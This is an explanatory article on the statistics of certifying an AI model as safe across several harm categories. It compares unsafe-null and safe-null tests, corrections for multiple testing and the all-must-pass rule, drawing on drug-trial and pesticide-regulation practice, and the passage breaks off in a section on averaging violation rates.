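# Weighted Closed Testing for Declaring an AI Model Safe Across Many Harm Categories

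## The statistics behind a safety verdict

Weighted closed testing is a family of statistical procedures for drawing several conclusions from one set of data while limiting the chance that even one of them is false. The weights let an analyst give some conclusions priority over others. These procedures are usually used in clinical trials, where a single study may measure a drug's effect on deaths, strokes and symptoms, and a regulator wants to know which of the claimed effects are real. People who decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release now face a similar problem. A safety suite, a collection of prompts written to draw harmful responses out of a model, gives a separate score for each of many kinds of harm, and they must turn those scores into a pass or a fail.

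A harm category is a kind of harmful behaviour that a test suite covers with its own set of prompts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark with twelve harm categories, including hate, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. The official test gives the model 1,000 confidential prompts in each category. An ensemble of other language models then labels each response as violating the policy or not, and the score is the percentage of responses that violate it. MLCommons, the association that runs the benchmark, has kept the number of categories at twelve. Developers break down their own results similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's recent models, reports rates of safe responses across safety categories.

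Most of this evidence comes as simple proportions. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of responses that pass or fail, typically with no confidence interval. This share describes the model's responses to the prompts that the testers happened to use. The decision depends on the violation rate, which is the probability that the model's response to a prompt drawn from a category breaks the policy. Nobody observes this rate directly.

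That rate depends on both the model and the prompts. OpenAI built its main test set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. A 1% violation rate on prompts like these means something very different from 1% on everyday requests. A category counts as safe only if its violation rate is below a set limit, and whoever sets that limit has to choose it for a particular kind of prompt before seeing any results. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives the example of responses that are safe with probability at least 0.99 on prompts meant to elicit harm, which amounts to a limit of 1%.

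MLCommons is stricter at the top of its scale, where the grade "Excellent" requires a score of 0.1% or less. Its other grades only compare a system with a reference system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good", but neither grade shows whether a model is under a fixed limit. Even "Excellent" is a cut-off on the observed score. A model with a true violation rate of 0.2% in some category, double the threshold, would still earn the grade in that category about 41% of the time in a test of 1,000 prompts, because by luck it would produce at most one violation.

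### Testing one category

A hypothesis test deals with luck of this kind. It starts from a statement, the null hypothesis, which the tester gives up only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely were it true. To certify a category as safe, the tester makes the bad news the null hypothesis. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up the certification of language models this way. With $\theta$ for the violation rate and $L$ for the limit, the two competing statements are

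$$H_0: \theta \ge L \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \theta < L.$$

$H_0$ is the unsafe null, and rejecting it certifies the category. (A tester could also start from the assumption that the category is safe, which makes for a different test with a different meaning.)

A false certification happens when the tester certifies a category whose true violation rate is at or above the limit. The tester caps the probability of this at an error level chosen in advance, here 5%. The test's power is the probability that the tester certifies a safe category. Feng and colleagues point out that a false certification can put an unsafe model into deployment, and that low power can hold back a safe and useful one.

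The tester decides using a p-value. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) defines it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Under the unsafe null, "extreme" means surprisingly few violations. The tester rejects the null if the p-value is no larger than the error level. A p-value of 0.02 means that a category exactly at the limit would produce this few violations or fewer in 2% of repetitions of the test, not that the category has a 2% chance of being unsafe.

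For counts of violations the calculation needs no approximation. If the prompts are independent draws from the category and each response gets one correct label, the number of violations $X$ in $n$ prompts follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial p-value for $x$ observed violations is

$$p = P(X \le x) = \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{n}{j} L^{j} (1-L)^{n-j}.$$

The unsafe null covers every violation rate from $L$ upwards, but the formula needs only $L$ because a higher rate makes a low count even less likely. *StepCOPS* (2026), which applies a test of the same form to language models, states formally that under the null hypothesis the count is stochastically no smaller than a binomial count with rate $L$. Under the null, the p-value therefore has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower, and the same holds for any other level.

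### Four categories, 2,400 prompts

A small example suite has four categories: hate, fraud, self-harm and weapons of mass harm. Each has 600 prompts and a limit of 1%. Each also has a severity, a number for how bad a violation is. In this example, a weapons violation counts as six times as bad as a hateful response.

| Harm category | Severity | Prompts | Violations | p-value under the unsafe null |
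|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 | 600 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Fraud | 1 | 600 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 600 | 1 | 0.0170 |
| Weapons of mass harm | 6 | 600 | 1 | 0.0170 |

The severities are invented, and defensible ones would be hard to find. Only 36 of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the distinction on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

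At a violation rate of exactly 1%, the expected number of violations in 600 prompts is six. The probability of seeing none is $0.99^{600} = 0.0024$, which is the p-value for hate and fraud. The probability of seeing exactly one is $600 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{599} = 0.0146$. Adding the two gives 0.0170, the p-value for self-harm and weapons. The calculation doesn't include severity, so the evidence about the self-harm and weapons rates is identical, even though a weapons violation may be three times as bad.

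All four p-values are below 5%, so each category, tested alone, would earn its certificate. However, a second weapons violation would have raised that category's p-value to 0.061 and made it fail, even though two violations in 600 prompts is an observed rate of only a third of a percent. Such a failure would not show that the model is dangerous, because the sample may have been too small. The FDA warns that, in general, failing to reject a null hypothesis does not necessarily mean that it is true.

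Testers can also report the same evidence as an upper bound on the violation rate. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *Lumos* says earlier certifiers used, sets the bound so that the exact test would reject every rate above it. At the 5% level, zero violations in 600 prompts gives a bound of 0.50%, and one violation gives 0.79%. Both bounds are under 1%, which restates the certification. A reader who prefers a limit of 0.6% can also see that hate and fraud would still pass and the other two would not.

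Everything in this section assumes that the prompts are independent and the labels are correct. Neither assumption can be taken for granted. Ghosh and colleagues judged mistakes by the automatic evaluator to be the largest source of error they had observed in AILuminate.

### How many clean prompts a certificate needs

A handful of prompts cannot certify anything, however well the model behaves. The best possible result is a clean sheet, with no violations at all, and its p-value is $(1-L)^n$. Certification at error level $\alpha$ is therefore possible only when

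$$(1-L)^n \le \alpha, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-L)}.$$

For a limit of 1% and an error level of 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 prompts with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, the number is 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same two figures by calculating how often a model whose failure rate equals the limit would pass every prompt. The calculation works for any test with a pass-or-fail result. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies policies that software learns by trial and error, requires about 45 failure-free runs to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

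By the rule of three, the number of prompts required at the 5% level is roughly 3 divided by the limit, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A limit ten times stricter therefore requires about ten times as many prompts. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category are plenty for a limit of 1%, but too few to certify even one category at 0.1%, because a model exactly at that limit would still have a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses.

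These numbers are minimums, and even one violation raises them. With a 1% limit, a tester who sees one violation needs 473 prompts to certify the category, and one who sees two needs 628. The 600 prompts in the example are therefore enough if there is one violation, but not if there are two. *CORE-RL* similarly notes that the necessary number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold.

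Power falls for the same reason. Suppose the true violation rate in one of the four categories is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. The chance of at most one violation in 600 prompts is then 88%, so the category will probably pass. If the true rate is 0.5%, the category is still safe by the tester's definition, but its chance of passing drops to 20%. To earn certificates reliably, a developer has to build a model with violation rates well below the limit or test it on many more prompts.

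### Many tests at once

So far each category's test has used the full 5% error rate. If a model is unsafe in all twelve categories of a suite, and twelve independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false certification, the probability that all twelve avoid this error is $0.95^{12} = 0.54$. The tester therefore has a 46% chance of certifying at least one unsafe category.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis in a set. Drug regulators worry about it because a company that measures ten outcomes has ten chances to find an effect that isn't there. The FDA calculates that ten independent tests at 2.5% each give an ineffective drug about a 22% chance of at least one apparent success. Correlation between the outcomes may reduce the inflation, but the FDA still considers the error rate inflated.

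The crude remedy is to divide the error level among the tests. With four categories, each gets 1.25%. Hate and fraud still pass (p = 0.0024), but self-harm and weapons (p = 0.0170) no longer do, although the model and the evidence are the same. The increase in prompts is tolerable, since splitting 5% over twelve categories raises the number of clean prompts needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 546. Losing two of four certificates is more serious. Closed testing, which tests combinations of hypotheses as well as single ones, can often recover some of them without raising the family-wise error rate.

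### Three questions for a safety suite

How much of this correction a tester needs depends on the decision at hand.

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's single overall grade for people with a yes-or-no choice to make, such as whether to release a system or buy it. The only dangerous error in a single verdict on the whole model is a false certification. In the four-category example, that means passing the model when at least one of the four violation rates is 1% or more.

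Some users need to know which categories are safe. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers, for example, may care much more about fraud than about weapons chemistry, and AILuminate serves such users by grading each category separately. In this case the tester provides a list of categories declared safe, and including even one unsafe category is a false certification. The 46% applies here.

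Developers usually have more than one candidate model to consider for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and that most of the published results come from the final ones. A developer who runs ten snapshots through the four-category suite carries out forty tests, and unless the procedure limits the overall risk of error, each additional candidate gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. *StepCOPS* addresses the choice among several candidates by capping the probability of certifying any candidate that falls short of its declared standard.

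## Failing to find harm and showing safety are different tests

The tests so far have started from the unsafe null, so a model has to earn every certificate with evidence. A tester can also start from the safe null, the hypothesis that a category's violation rate is within its limit:

$$H_0: \theta < L \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \theta \ge L.$$

Rejecting the safe null flags the category as harmful. The evidence against it is a surprisingly high number of violations, so the p-value adds up the other end of the binomial distribution:

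$$p_{\text{flag}} = P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j=x}^{n} \binom{n}{j} L^{j}(1-L)^{n-j}.$$

With 600 prompts and a limit of 1%, as in the four-category example, a category exactly at the limit produces ten or more violations in 8.3% of tests and eleven or more in 4.2%. A tester working at the 5% level therefore flags a category at eleven or more violations. If the null hypothesis is instead that the category is unsafe, the same tester certifies it as safe only at zero or one violations. A count from two to ten leads to neither result because it is compatible with rates on both sides of the limit. If the tester treats every unflagged category as safe, a category with ten violations passes, although its observed rate is 1.7%.

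| | Safe null | Unsafe null |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting it | Flags a harm | Certifies the category |
| False rejection | False alarm about a safe category | False certification of an unsafe category |
| Missed rejection | An unsafe category gets no flag | A safe category gets no certificate |
| FWER control limits | The chance of any false alarm | The chance of any false certification |

The 5% error level caps only the rate of false rejections. When the null hypothesis is that a category is safe, a category with a true rate of 2%, double the limit, would still go unflagged in 35% of tests with 600 prompts. If the null hypothesis were that the category is unsafe, the test would certify it as safe less than once in 10,000 tests.

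Correcting for several categories makes rejection harder under either null, with opposite consequences for safety. Splitting the 5% over the four categories, which costs self-harm and weapons their certificates, also raises the count that triggers a flag from eleven to thirteen, so harmful categories become easier to overlook. (For the same reason, giving a severe category a larger share of the error level makes it easier to flag under one null and easier to certify under the other.)

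Drug regulators have long made this distinction. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European regulator EMEA, calls adjusting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when the tests serve to flag possible risks. But a company that wants to make a confirmed claim about safety has to treat it like any claim about effectiveness. Benda's *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (2017) presented a revision of the guideline and repeated the warning against adjusting tests that flag risks.

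### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Toxicologists have argued for forty years over the distinction between proof of hazard and proof of safety. A proof of hazard rejects the hypothesis that a substance has no effect. A proof of safety rejects the hypothesis that its effect is at least as large as some limit. Problems arise when people treat a failed proof of hazard as a proof of safety.

In 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported no clear evidence that the Love Canal chemical dump had contaminated the residential area around it. Stoline and Cook (1986), in *A Study of Statistical Aspects of the Love Canal Environmental Monitoring Study*, objected that the study probably had little power to detect differences in the prevalence of chemicals. Such a study could easily find no clear evidence of contamination even if the area was contaminated.

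Irwin Bross's 1985 paper in *Biometrics* was titled "Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard", and this is true for rare violations. With a limit of 1%, two violations in only 20 prompts are enough to flag a model (p = 0.017), but certifying one takes at least 299 prompts. This is because a bad model can exceed the limit by ten or twenty percentage points, which takes few prompts to detect, while even a perfect model is only one point below it. Steven Millard discussed the subject in the same journal in 1987, in "Proof of Safety vs. Proof of Hazard", and a 1990 reply considered how testers should balance the two errors.

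In the traditional field study used in European pesticide regulation, researchers compare honeybee colonies near treated fields with control colonies and test the hypothesis of no effect. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment*, cite an estimate that none of 63 such studies of neonicotinoid insecticides had enough power to detect a 7% reduction in colony size, and that fewer than 27% could detect a loss of more than 35%. They suggest that such weak studies may help explain why several pesticides passed and later turned out to harm pollinators.

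In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reversed the null hypothesis. A pesticide now counts as low risk only if the study rejects the hypothesis that it shrinks bee colonies by 10% or more. EFSA's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* assumes harm at the outset because these studies take place only after earlier tests have failed to exclude a risk. It also notes that people often interpret a non-significant result as showing no effect at all.

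Critics replied that the new test requires too many field sites. They proposed a variant that measures the loss from the lower end of the control group's confidence interval instead of its average, and more harmless pesticides passed. In simulations, Wintermantel and colleagues found that the variant had no real advantage, because the two tests approved harmless pesticides equally often once they gave the same protection against harmful ones. EFSA accepts a 20% error level at the threshold, and the variant had to be run at a nominal level of about 2% to achieve that. At a nominal 20%, with the now typical six sites per treatment, it passed half of the pesticides that reduced colonies by 12%.

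That also seems the right way to balance the two errors in AI testing. A tester who finds certification too demanding can collect more data or openly accept an error level of 10% or 20%. Switching to the null hypothesis that the model is safe also lets more models pass, but it sets no limit on how many of them are dangerous.

### Three rules for releasing a model

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, measure how much the choice matters when a developer wants to replace an existing model, the incumbent, with an updated one. They divide the evaluation into slices, such as languages or groups of customers, which play the part of harm categories. In each slice, $D$ is the true change in the average score, and a negative change means that the new model is worse. The developer tolerates a drop of at most $\varepsilon$.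 The test data give an estimate $\widehat D$ with standard error $\sigma$, and $z$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer could then release the model under any of three conditions:

$$\text{Point estimate:} \quad \widehat D \ge -\varepsilon$$

$$\text{No detected harm:} \quad \widehat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

$$\text{Non-inferiority certificate:} \quad \widehat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

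The point-estimate rule ignores uncertainty. The no-detected-harm rule tests the null hypothesis that the model is safe, and blocks the model only if even the upper end of the plausible range is unacceptable. The certificate, whose formula differs from that rule's by one sign, tests the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe and requires the lower end of the range to be acceptable.

Suppose the new model is truly worse by 0.20, four times a tolerance of 0.05, and the estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.10. The model passes the no-detected-harm rule if the estimate is −0.2145 or higher, which happens with probability 0.558. The certificate requires an estimate of at least +0.1145, which has a probability of about 0.00083. Noisier data make the no-detected-harm rule more dangerous. If the standard error doubles to 0.20, the probability of releasing this model under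 that rule rises to 0.81, while the probability of certifying it stays below 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated tests with many slices. Each example raised or lowered the score by 0.2, and the tolerance was an average drop of 0.02. Their harmful model had an average change of −0.022 in one slice and +0.08 in all the others. Their safe model improved every slice by 0.01. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting, and with 512 examples per slice the rules released the models at these rates:

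| Release rule | Model | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Harmful | 41.16% | 40.60% | 40.87% |
| No detected harm | Harmful | 92.74% | 98.86% | 99.73% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | Harmful | 2.89% | 2.63% | 2.61% |
| Exact non-inferiority test | Safe | 96.03% | 69.36% | 23.94% |

The 99.73% figure is so high partly because the harmful model is only 0.002 beyond the tolerance, and any test of the safe null that caps false alarms has to pass nearly all models at the limit. A worse model would be easier to catch, but a binomial calculation for the same set-up shows that with 32 slices, the average change in the bad slice would have to reach about −0.06, three times the tolerance, before the no-detected-harm rule blocked the model in 95% of trials.

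### Why correcting for more slices releases more harmful models

The rise from 92.74% to 99.73% comes from the multiplicity correction. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the slices. With 32 slices, each gets 0.16%. This smaller error level requires stronger evidence of harm, so $z$ rises from 1.645 to 2.955. The larger $z$ raises the upper bound $\widehat D + z\sigma$, which makes it more likely to exceed the tolerance.

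In the normal example, the lowest estimate that passes falls from −0.2145 to −0.3455, so the same harmful slice, with the same data, passes with probability 0.93 instead of 0.56.

In the simulation, an average of about 228 of the 512 examples in the harmful slice raise the score. With only one slice, the developer blocks the model if 211 or fewer examples raise the score. With 32 slices, that threshold drops to 196. The other 31 slices could also lead the developer to block the model, but they improved so much that they almost never do. Even if all 32 slices were independent and as harmful as the bad one, the developer would block the model only about 8% of the time.

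The exact non-inferiority test requires at least 250 such examples in every slice. This minimum stays the same however many slices there are, because a single verdict on the whole model needs no correction for multiple testing. Adding slices can only make the test's release condition harder to meet.

Toxicologists have the same problem when they compare several doses of a substance with a control group. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, notes that the widely recommended Dunnett test misses more hazards than separate, uncorrected tests because it controls the family-wise error rate. He considers the uncorrected tests defensible for risk assessment. If a developer releases any model in which the tests find no harm, leaving out the correction at least makes those tests more sensitive. But finding no harm doesn't show that the model is safe. The one-slice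 simulation needed no correction, and the harmful model still passed 92.74% of the time.

### What the safe null is good for

The safe null suits monitoring and triage, where a flag starts an investigation and the lack of one doesn't establish safety. A team that checks a deployed model's responses every day across hundreds of topics can't investigate everything. It needs to know which spikes in violations are probably real, so it makes sense to cap false alarms. A topic with only 20 responses this week can still be flagged if two or more of them break the policy, but 20 responses are too few to certify it against a 1% limit, even if none of them do.

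Fairness is also a reason to start from the safe null when data are scarce. A tester who starts from the unsafe null withholds the certificate from good and bad models alike until there is enough evidence. In the last row of the simulation table, a model that had improved in all 32 slices failed to get the certificate about three times out of four. With 128 examples per slice, it failed in all 20,000 trials.

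Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and continued the training to produce updated versions. In one set of runs, the proposed replacements averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy, against 94.8% for the incumbent. None was certified, so the procedure kept the incumbent all five times. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. With the general-purpose bound they used, they would have needed about 6,700 just to shrink the uncertainty to the size of the tolerance.

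Keeping the incumbent is acceptable if it already works well. But a developer with no earlier certified model has nothing safe to fall back on, and a hospital or school waiting for a useful product is worse off for the delay. These are good reasons to collect data before the decision, or to allow a limited release that produces more of it, but weaker reasons to call the model safe in the meantime.

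*The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* draws on Karl Popper to defend relying on failed searches for harm. It argues that no number of harmless instances can prove a substance safe, so the best anyone can do is try plausible worst cases and fail to show that it is unsafe. This is convincing if "safe" means that harm never happens. But if "safe" means that a model's violation rate is below a limit such as 1%, testers can use data to reject the hypothesis that the rate is 1% or more, and they know how often they would reject it wrongly. A failed search for harm is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would probably have found harm if the model were unsafe.

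### Does enough data make the rules agree?

Defenders of the no-detected-harm rule can reply that this is a small-sample problem, and they are partly right. With 600 prompts and a 1% limit, a model with an observed rate between 0.33% and 1.67% is neither certified nor flagged. With 10,000 prompts, that undecided range shrinks to between 0.84% and 1.17%. In the normal example, four times as much data would halve the standard error and cut the chance of releasing the harmful model from 56% to 9%. With enough data, the two nulls lead to the same decision for a model whose true rate is well away from the limit.

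When a model is close to the limit, the two rules may need a very large sample to agree. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 32-slice simulation with 2,048 examples per slice, and the exact non-inferiority test released the harmful model in 1.57% of trials. By a binomial calculation, the no-detected-harm rule would release it about 99.4% of the time at that sample size, hardly less often than with 512 examples. Lowering that rate to 5% would take roughly 210,000 examples per slice. For a model exactly at the limit, the rules never converge. With any amount of data, the non-inferiority test has at most a 5% chance of certifying it, and in a one-slice test the no-detected-harm rule has at least a 95% chance of releasing it.

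The reply also depends on someone supplying the data. Under the safe null, a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to test it as little as possible. A category with a true violation rate of 5%, five times the limit, has a 74% chance of not being flagged in a test of 20 prompts and almost no chance in a test of 600. Hothorn criticizes the same problem in toxicology, where a smaller sample makes a claim of safety more likely. The unsafe null reverses this incentive, which Wintermantel and colleagues count among the main advantages of EFSA's change.

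Their simulations also suggest that proving safety seems to require so much more data partly because regulators never properly enforced the older test for detecting harm. To show with 80% power that a pesticide with a true effect of 5% is low risk, a company would need about 34 sites per treatment under the new guidance. The 2013 guidance kept the null of no effect but required 80% power to detect a 7% loss, which would have taken 41 sites. The new rule needs fewer sites partly because it allows a 10% loss and a 20% error level, where the old one used 7% and 5%. Both numbers of sites are far above the usual six. A developer who promises to use the no-detected-harm rule only with enough data would therefore also need a large test.

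### A test that could not have found the harm

If a test cannot detect a harm, adding more prompts will not fix it. Senn (1993), in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, examined clinical trials meant to show that a new drug is as good as an established one. He calls a trial competent if it can detect a difference that exists. Finding a difference shows that the trial was competent, but a trial that finds none cannot show whether the drugs were equal or the difference could not appear in the patients enrolled.

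Senn works this out with a simple probability model, which assumes a 50% chance that two drugs are equal and, if they are not, a 50% chance that the trial is competent. Equal drugs produce an apparent difference 5% of the time, and an incompetent trial detects a real difference no more often than that. As the competent trial's power approaches 100%, the probability that the drugs are equal after a result of "no difference" rises only to two-thirds, whereas it would approach certainty if the trial were known to be competent. After an observed difference, the probability that the drugs differ is 91%, despite the same doubt about competence.

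Senn stresses that swapping the nulls does not remove the problem. If a suite's prompts are too weak to elicit harmful responses, or its judge fails to recognise them, a dangerous model will show zero violations in 600 prompts and be certified. Senn also observes that blinding, which hides from investigators which drug each patient received, gives less protection in these trials because investigators can bias the results towards equality without that information. Likewise, a judge that labels every response harmless makes every model look safe, even when the models' identities are hidden.

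Toxicologists guard against this with a positive control, a substance known to be harmful. If the assay doesn't detect that harm, they have no reason to trust its negative results for other substances. In one example from Hothorn, researchers testing whether hydroquinone causes genetic damage in cells used cyclophosphamide as the control. It produced at least 5.9 times as much damage as no treatment, so the assay could evidently detect the effect. The guidelines call for control doses with weak or moderate effects, since even a poor assay can detect a strong effect.

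A safety tester could borrow the method by running a model with a known violation rate, only somewhat above the limit, through the same prompts and judge. If that model earns a certificate far more than 5% of the time, certificates for other models deserve little trust. If it fails as it should, the tester has evidence that the suite can detect the kinds of violation this model commits, though not necessarily another model's.

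## One verdict for the whole model

Releasing a model is a single decision, so the results for hate, fraud, self-harm and weapons have to be combined into one answer. A tester can require the model to pass in every category or require a low average across categories. Requiring a pass in every category limits the risk of certifying an unsafe model and needs no correction for multiple tests. Requiring a low average does not limit that risk, because the average can be low while one category is far over its limit.

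### The all-must-pass rule

Under the all-must-pass rule, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, the tester certifies the model only if every category passes its own test at the full error level. With $p_s$ for the p-value in category $s$ and $\alpha$ for the error level, the condition is

$$\max_s p_s \le \alpha.$$

The verdict depends only on the largest p-value. In the four-category example, that is 0.0170, so the model passes at the 5% level. A second weapons violation would have made it fail, regardless of the results in the other three categories.

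The null hypothesis is now a statement about the whole model: at least one category has a violation rate at or above its limit. Zhang and colleagues give the standard proof that the rule rarely rejects this hypothesis when it is true. If it is true, at least one category is unsafe. Call one such category $u$. The tester cannot certify the model unless $u$ passes its test, so with $K$ categories

$$P(\text{certify}) = P(p_1 \le \alpha, \dots, p_K \le \alpha) \le P(p_u \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

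The first inequality holds because the probability that several events all happen cannot exceed the probability that any one of them happens. The second is the ordinary guarantee for a single test. The argument holds for any relationship among the categories' results, including when they are independent, rise and fall together, or move in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the dependence between slices in their 32-slice simulation by letting shared random numbers determine none, half or all of the outcomes. The rule released the harmful model in fewer than 5% of trials in all three settings.

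The 46% risk from twelve uncorrected tests arises only when the tester makes twelve separate claims, not one claim about the whole model.

The rule's actual risk is often far below 5%. In the example, a category exactly at the 1% limit passes in only 1.7% of tests, because the number of violations is always a whole number. If all four categories were exactly at the limit, the model would pass about once in 12 million tests if their results were independent, and in 1.7% of tests if their results always agreed. The risk comes closest to 5% when one category is at its limit and the others are so safe that they are almost certain to pass.

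### Why testing weights play no part

A testing weight is a category's share of the error level, but here every category is tested at the full 5%. Suppose a tester instead divides the 5% in proportion to the severities in the example, so that weapons gets 3%, self-harm 1%, and hate and fraud 0.5% each. The p-value for self-harm, 0.0170, is now above its 1% share, so the model fails on the same evidence with which it passed before. Dividing the error level pushes the risk of false certification below 5%, but the tester had already accepted a 5% risk, and the stricter test makes safe models more likely to fail.

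Dividing the 5% among the slices can make a safe model much harder to certify. Zhang and colleagues included a version of their exact test that does this. With 32 slices and 512 examples in each, the division cut the release rate for the harmful model from 2.61% to 0.05%. By a binomial calculation, it would also have cut the rate for their safe model from 23.94% to less than 0.001%.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a plan that seems to include an unnecessary division of this kind. The researchers looked for new types of failure in a sample of about 700,000. If none turned up ten or more times, they would draw their conclusion at a family-wise level of 5%, with a frequency threshold of 0.00286%. This threshold comes from dividing the 5% among ten new types, the most they assumed could exist. If their only conclusion is that every new type is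 rarer than the threshold, they can use the full 5%, and the same data would support a lower threshold of about 0.00224%.

Once the model has passed, the tester can say that all four categories are under their limits, because this is the same claim. The tester cannot add, with the same 5% risk, that hate and fraud are below 0.50% and self-harm and weapons are below 0.79%, because each of those upper bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If the model fails, the tester cannot certify anything under this rule and has to correct for multiple tests to certify the categories that did pass.

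### What the rule costs a safe model

A safe model must pass every test, and it can fail any of them by chance. If the tests in twelve independent categories each have 80% power, a safe model passes them all with probability $0.8^{12} = 0.069$, or about 7%. For a 95% chance of passing all twelve, each test needs a power of $0.95^{1/12} = 0.9957$, or about 99.6%.

In the four-category example, a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% in every category has an 88% chance of passing each test but only a 59% chance of passing all four. With twelve such categories, the chance of passing every test would be 21%.

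Low power also makes a pass less informative. The rule limits how often unsafe models pass, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, is different from the probability that a particular released model is unsafe. Suppose that half of the models that reach the tester are unsafe and that these pass 5% of the time, the most the rule allows. About 42% of the certified models are then unsafe if safe models pass 7% of the time, compared with 5% if safe models pass 95% of the time.

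More data can restore the power, and the amount grows slowly with the number of categories. For scores that stay within a known range, Zhang and colleagues derive a sample size per category that is always sufficient:

$$n \ge \frac{W^2}{2\gamma^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(K/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Here $W$ is the width of the range, $\gamma$ is the distance between the model's true result and the limit, $K$ is the number of categories, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of turning down a safe model. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, going from one category to twelve multiplies $n$ by about 1.6. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies $n$ by four.

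The exact binomial test needs far fewer prompts than this general formula, but the pattern is similar. If the true rate is 0.1% and the limit is 1%, a tester needs 628 prompts for at least a 95% chance of certifying a single category, and 913 prompts per category for the same chance of certifying twelve such categories together. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category would therefore be enough for this model, but not for one whose true rate is 0.5% in every category. That model would pass each test with probability 44% and all twelve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

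Positive dependence between the results reduces the loss, because the model's unlucky results then tend to occur together. If all twelve categories always passed or failed together, the chance of passing overall would be 80% instead of 7%. If the test statistics were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance would be about 35%.

However, this dependence has to appear across repeated tests of one model with new prompts. Developers who reduce fraud also tend to reduce hate, but that is a correlation across different models, so it isn't enough. When a suite draws separate prompts for every category, there is little reason to expect one model's category results to be correlated, and the tester should plan for near-independence.

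### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators apply the all-must-pass rule to outcomes called co-primary endpoints. A drug must succeed on all of them to be considered effective. The FDA's final guidance of October 2022 uses migraine as an example. One approach requires a drug to increase both the share of patients who have no headache two hours after a dose and the share who are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Trials of combination vaccines similarly aim to show success against each pathogen separately.

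The FDA requires no correction in these trials because there is "only one path that leads to a successful outcome". Its January 2017 draft already discussed co-primary endpoints under a heading about cases in which the error rate is not inflated or needs no statistical adjustment.

According to the FDA's guidance, requiring success on every endpoint lowers the chance of overall success. If two independent endpoints each have 80% power, the chance of succeeding on both is 64%, and each needs about 90% power to raise that chance to 80%. The FDA advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the additional ones are clinically very important. A suite with twelve harm categories goes well beyond two, but a tester can usually add prompts far more cheaply than a drug company can add patients.

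Some statisticians have proposed recovering the lost power by relaxing each test, for example to 6% or 7% when the target is 5%. The FDA rejects this, saying it would weaken the evidence for each effect it considers critical. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, objected that the unrelaxed rule can be much stricter than its stated error level. With two independent tests at 2.5%, a drug with no effect on either endpoint has a 0.0625% chance of approval. Testing each endpoint at about 15.8%, the square root of 2.5%, would raise that chance to the intended 2.5% and give much higher power. They acknowledge that the right adjustment varies with how the tests depend on each other.

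The false approval rate also depends on which null hypotheses are true. Under the relaxed rule, a drug that works extremely well on one endpoint and not at all on the other would be approved about 15.8% of the time. For four harm categories, the same relaxation would raise the error level in each from 5% to 47%, which allows five violations in 600 prompts. A model that never breaks the policy on hate, fraud or self-harm but has a violation rate on weapons exactly at the 1% limit would then pass 44% of the time. Developers can easily fix three problems and miss a fourth, so the FDA's refusal to relax the rule seems right for safety suites too.

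### What an average can hide

A model with a single bad category can also pass a limit on the average violation rate. Suppose the true violation rates are 0% for hate, fraud and self-harm and 3% for weapons. With equal numbers of prompts in each category, the average is 0.75%, which is under a limit of 1%, although the weapons rate is three times that limit.

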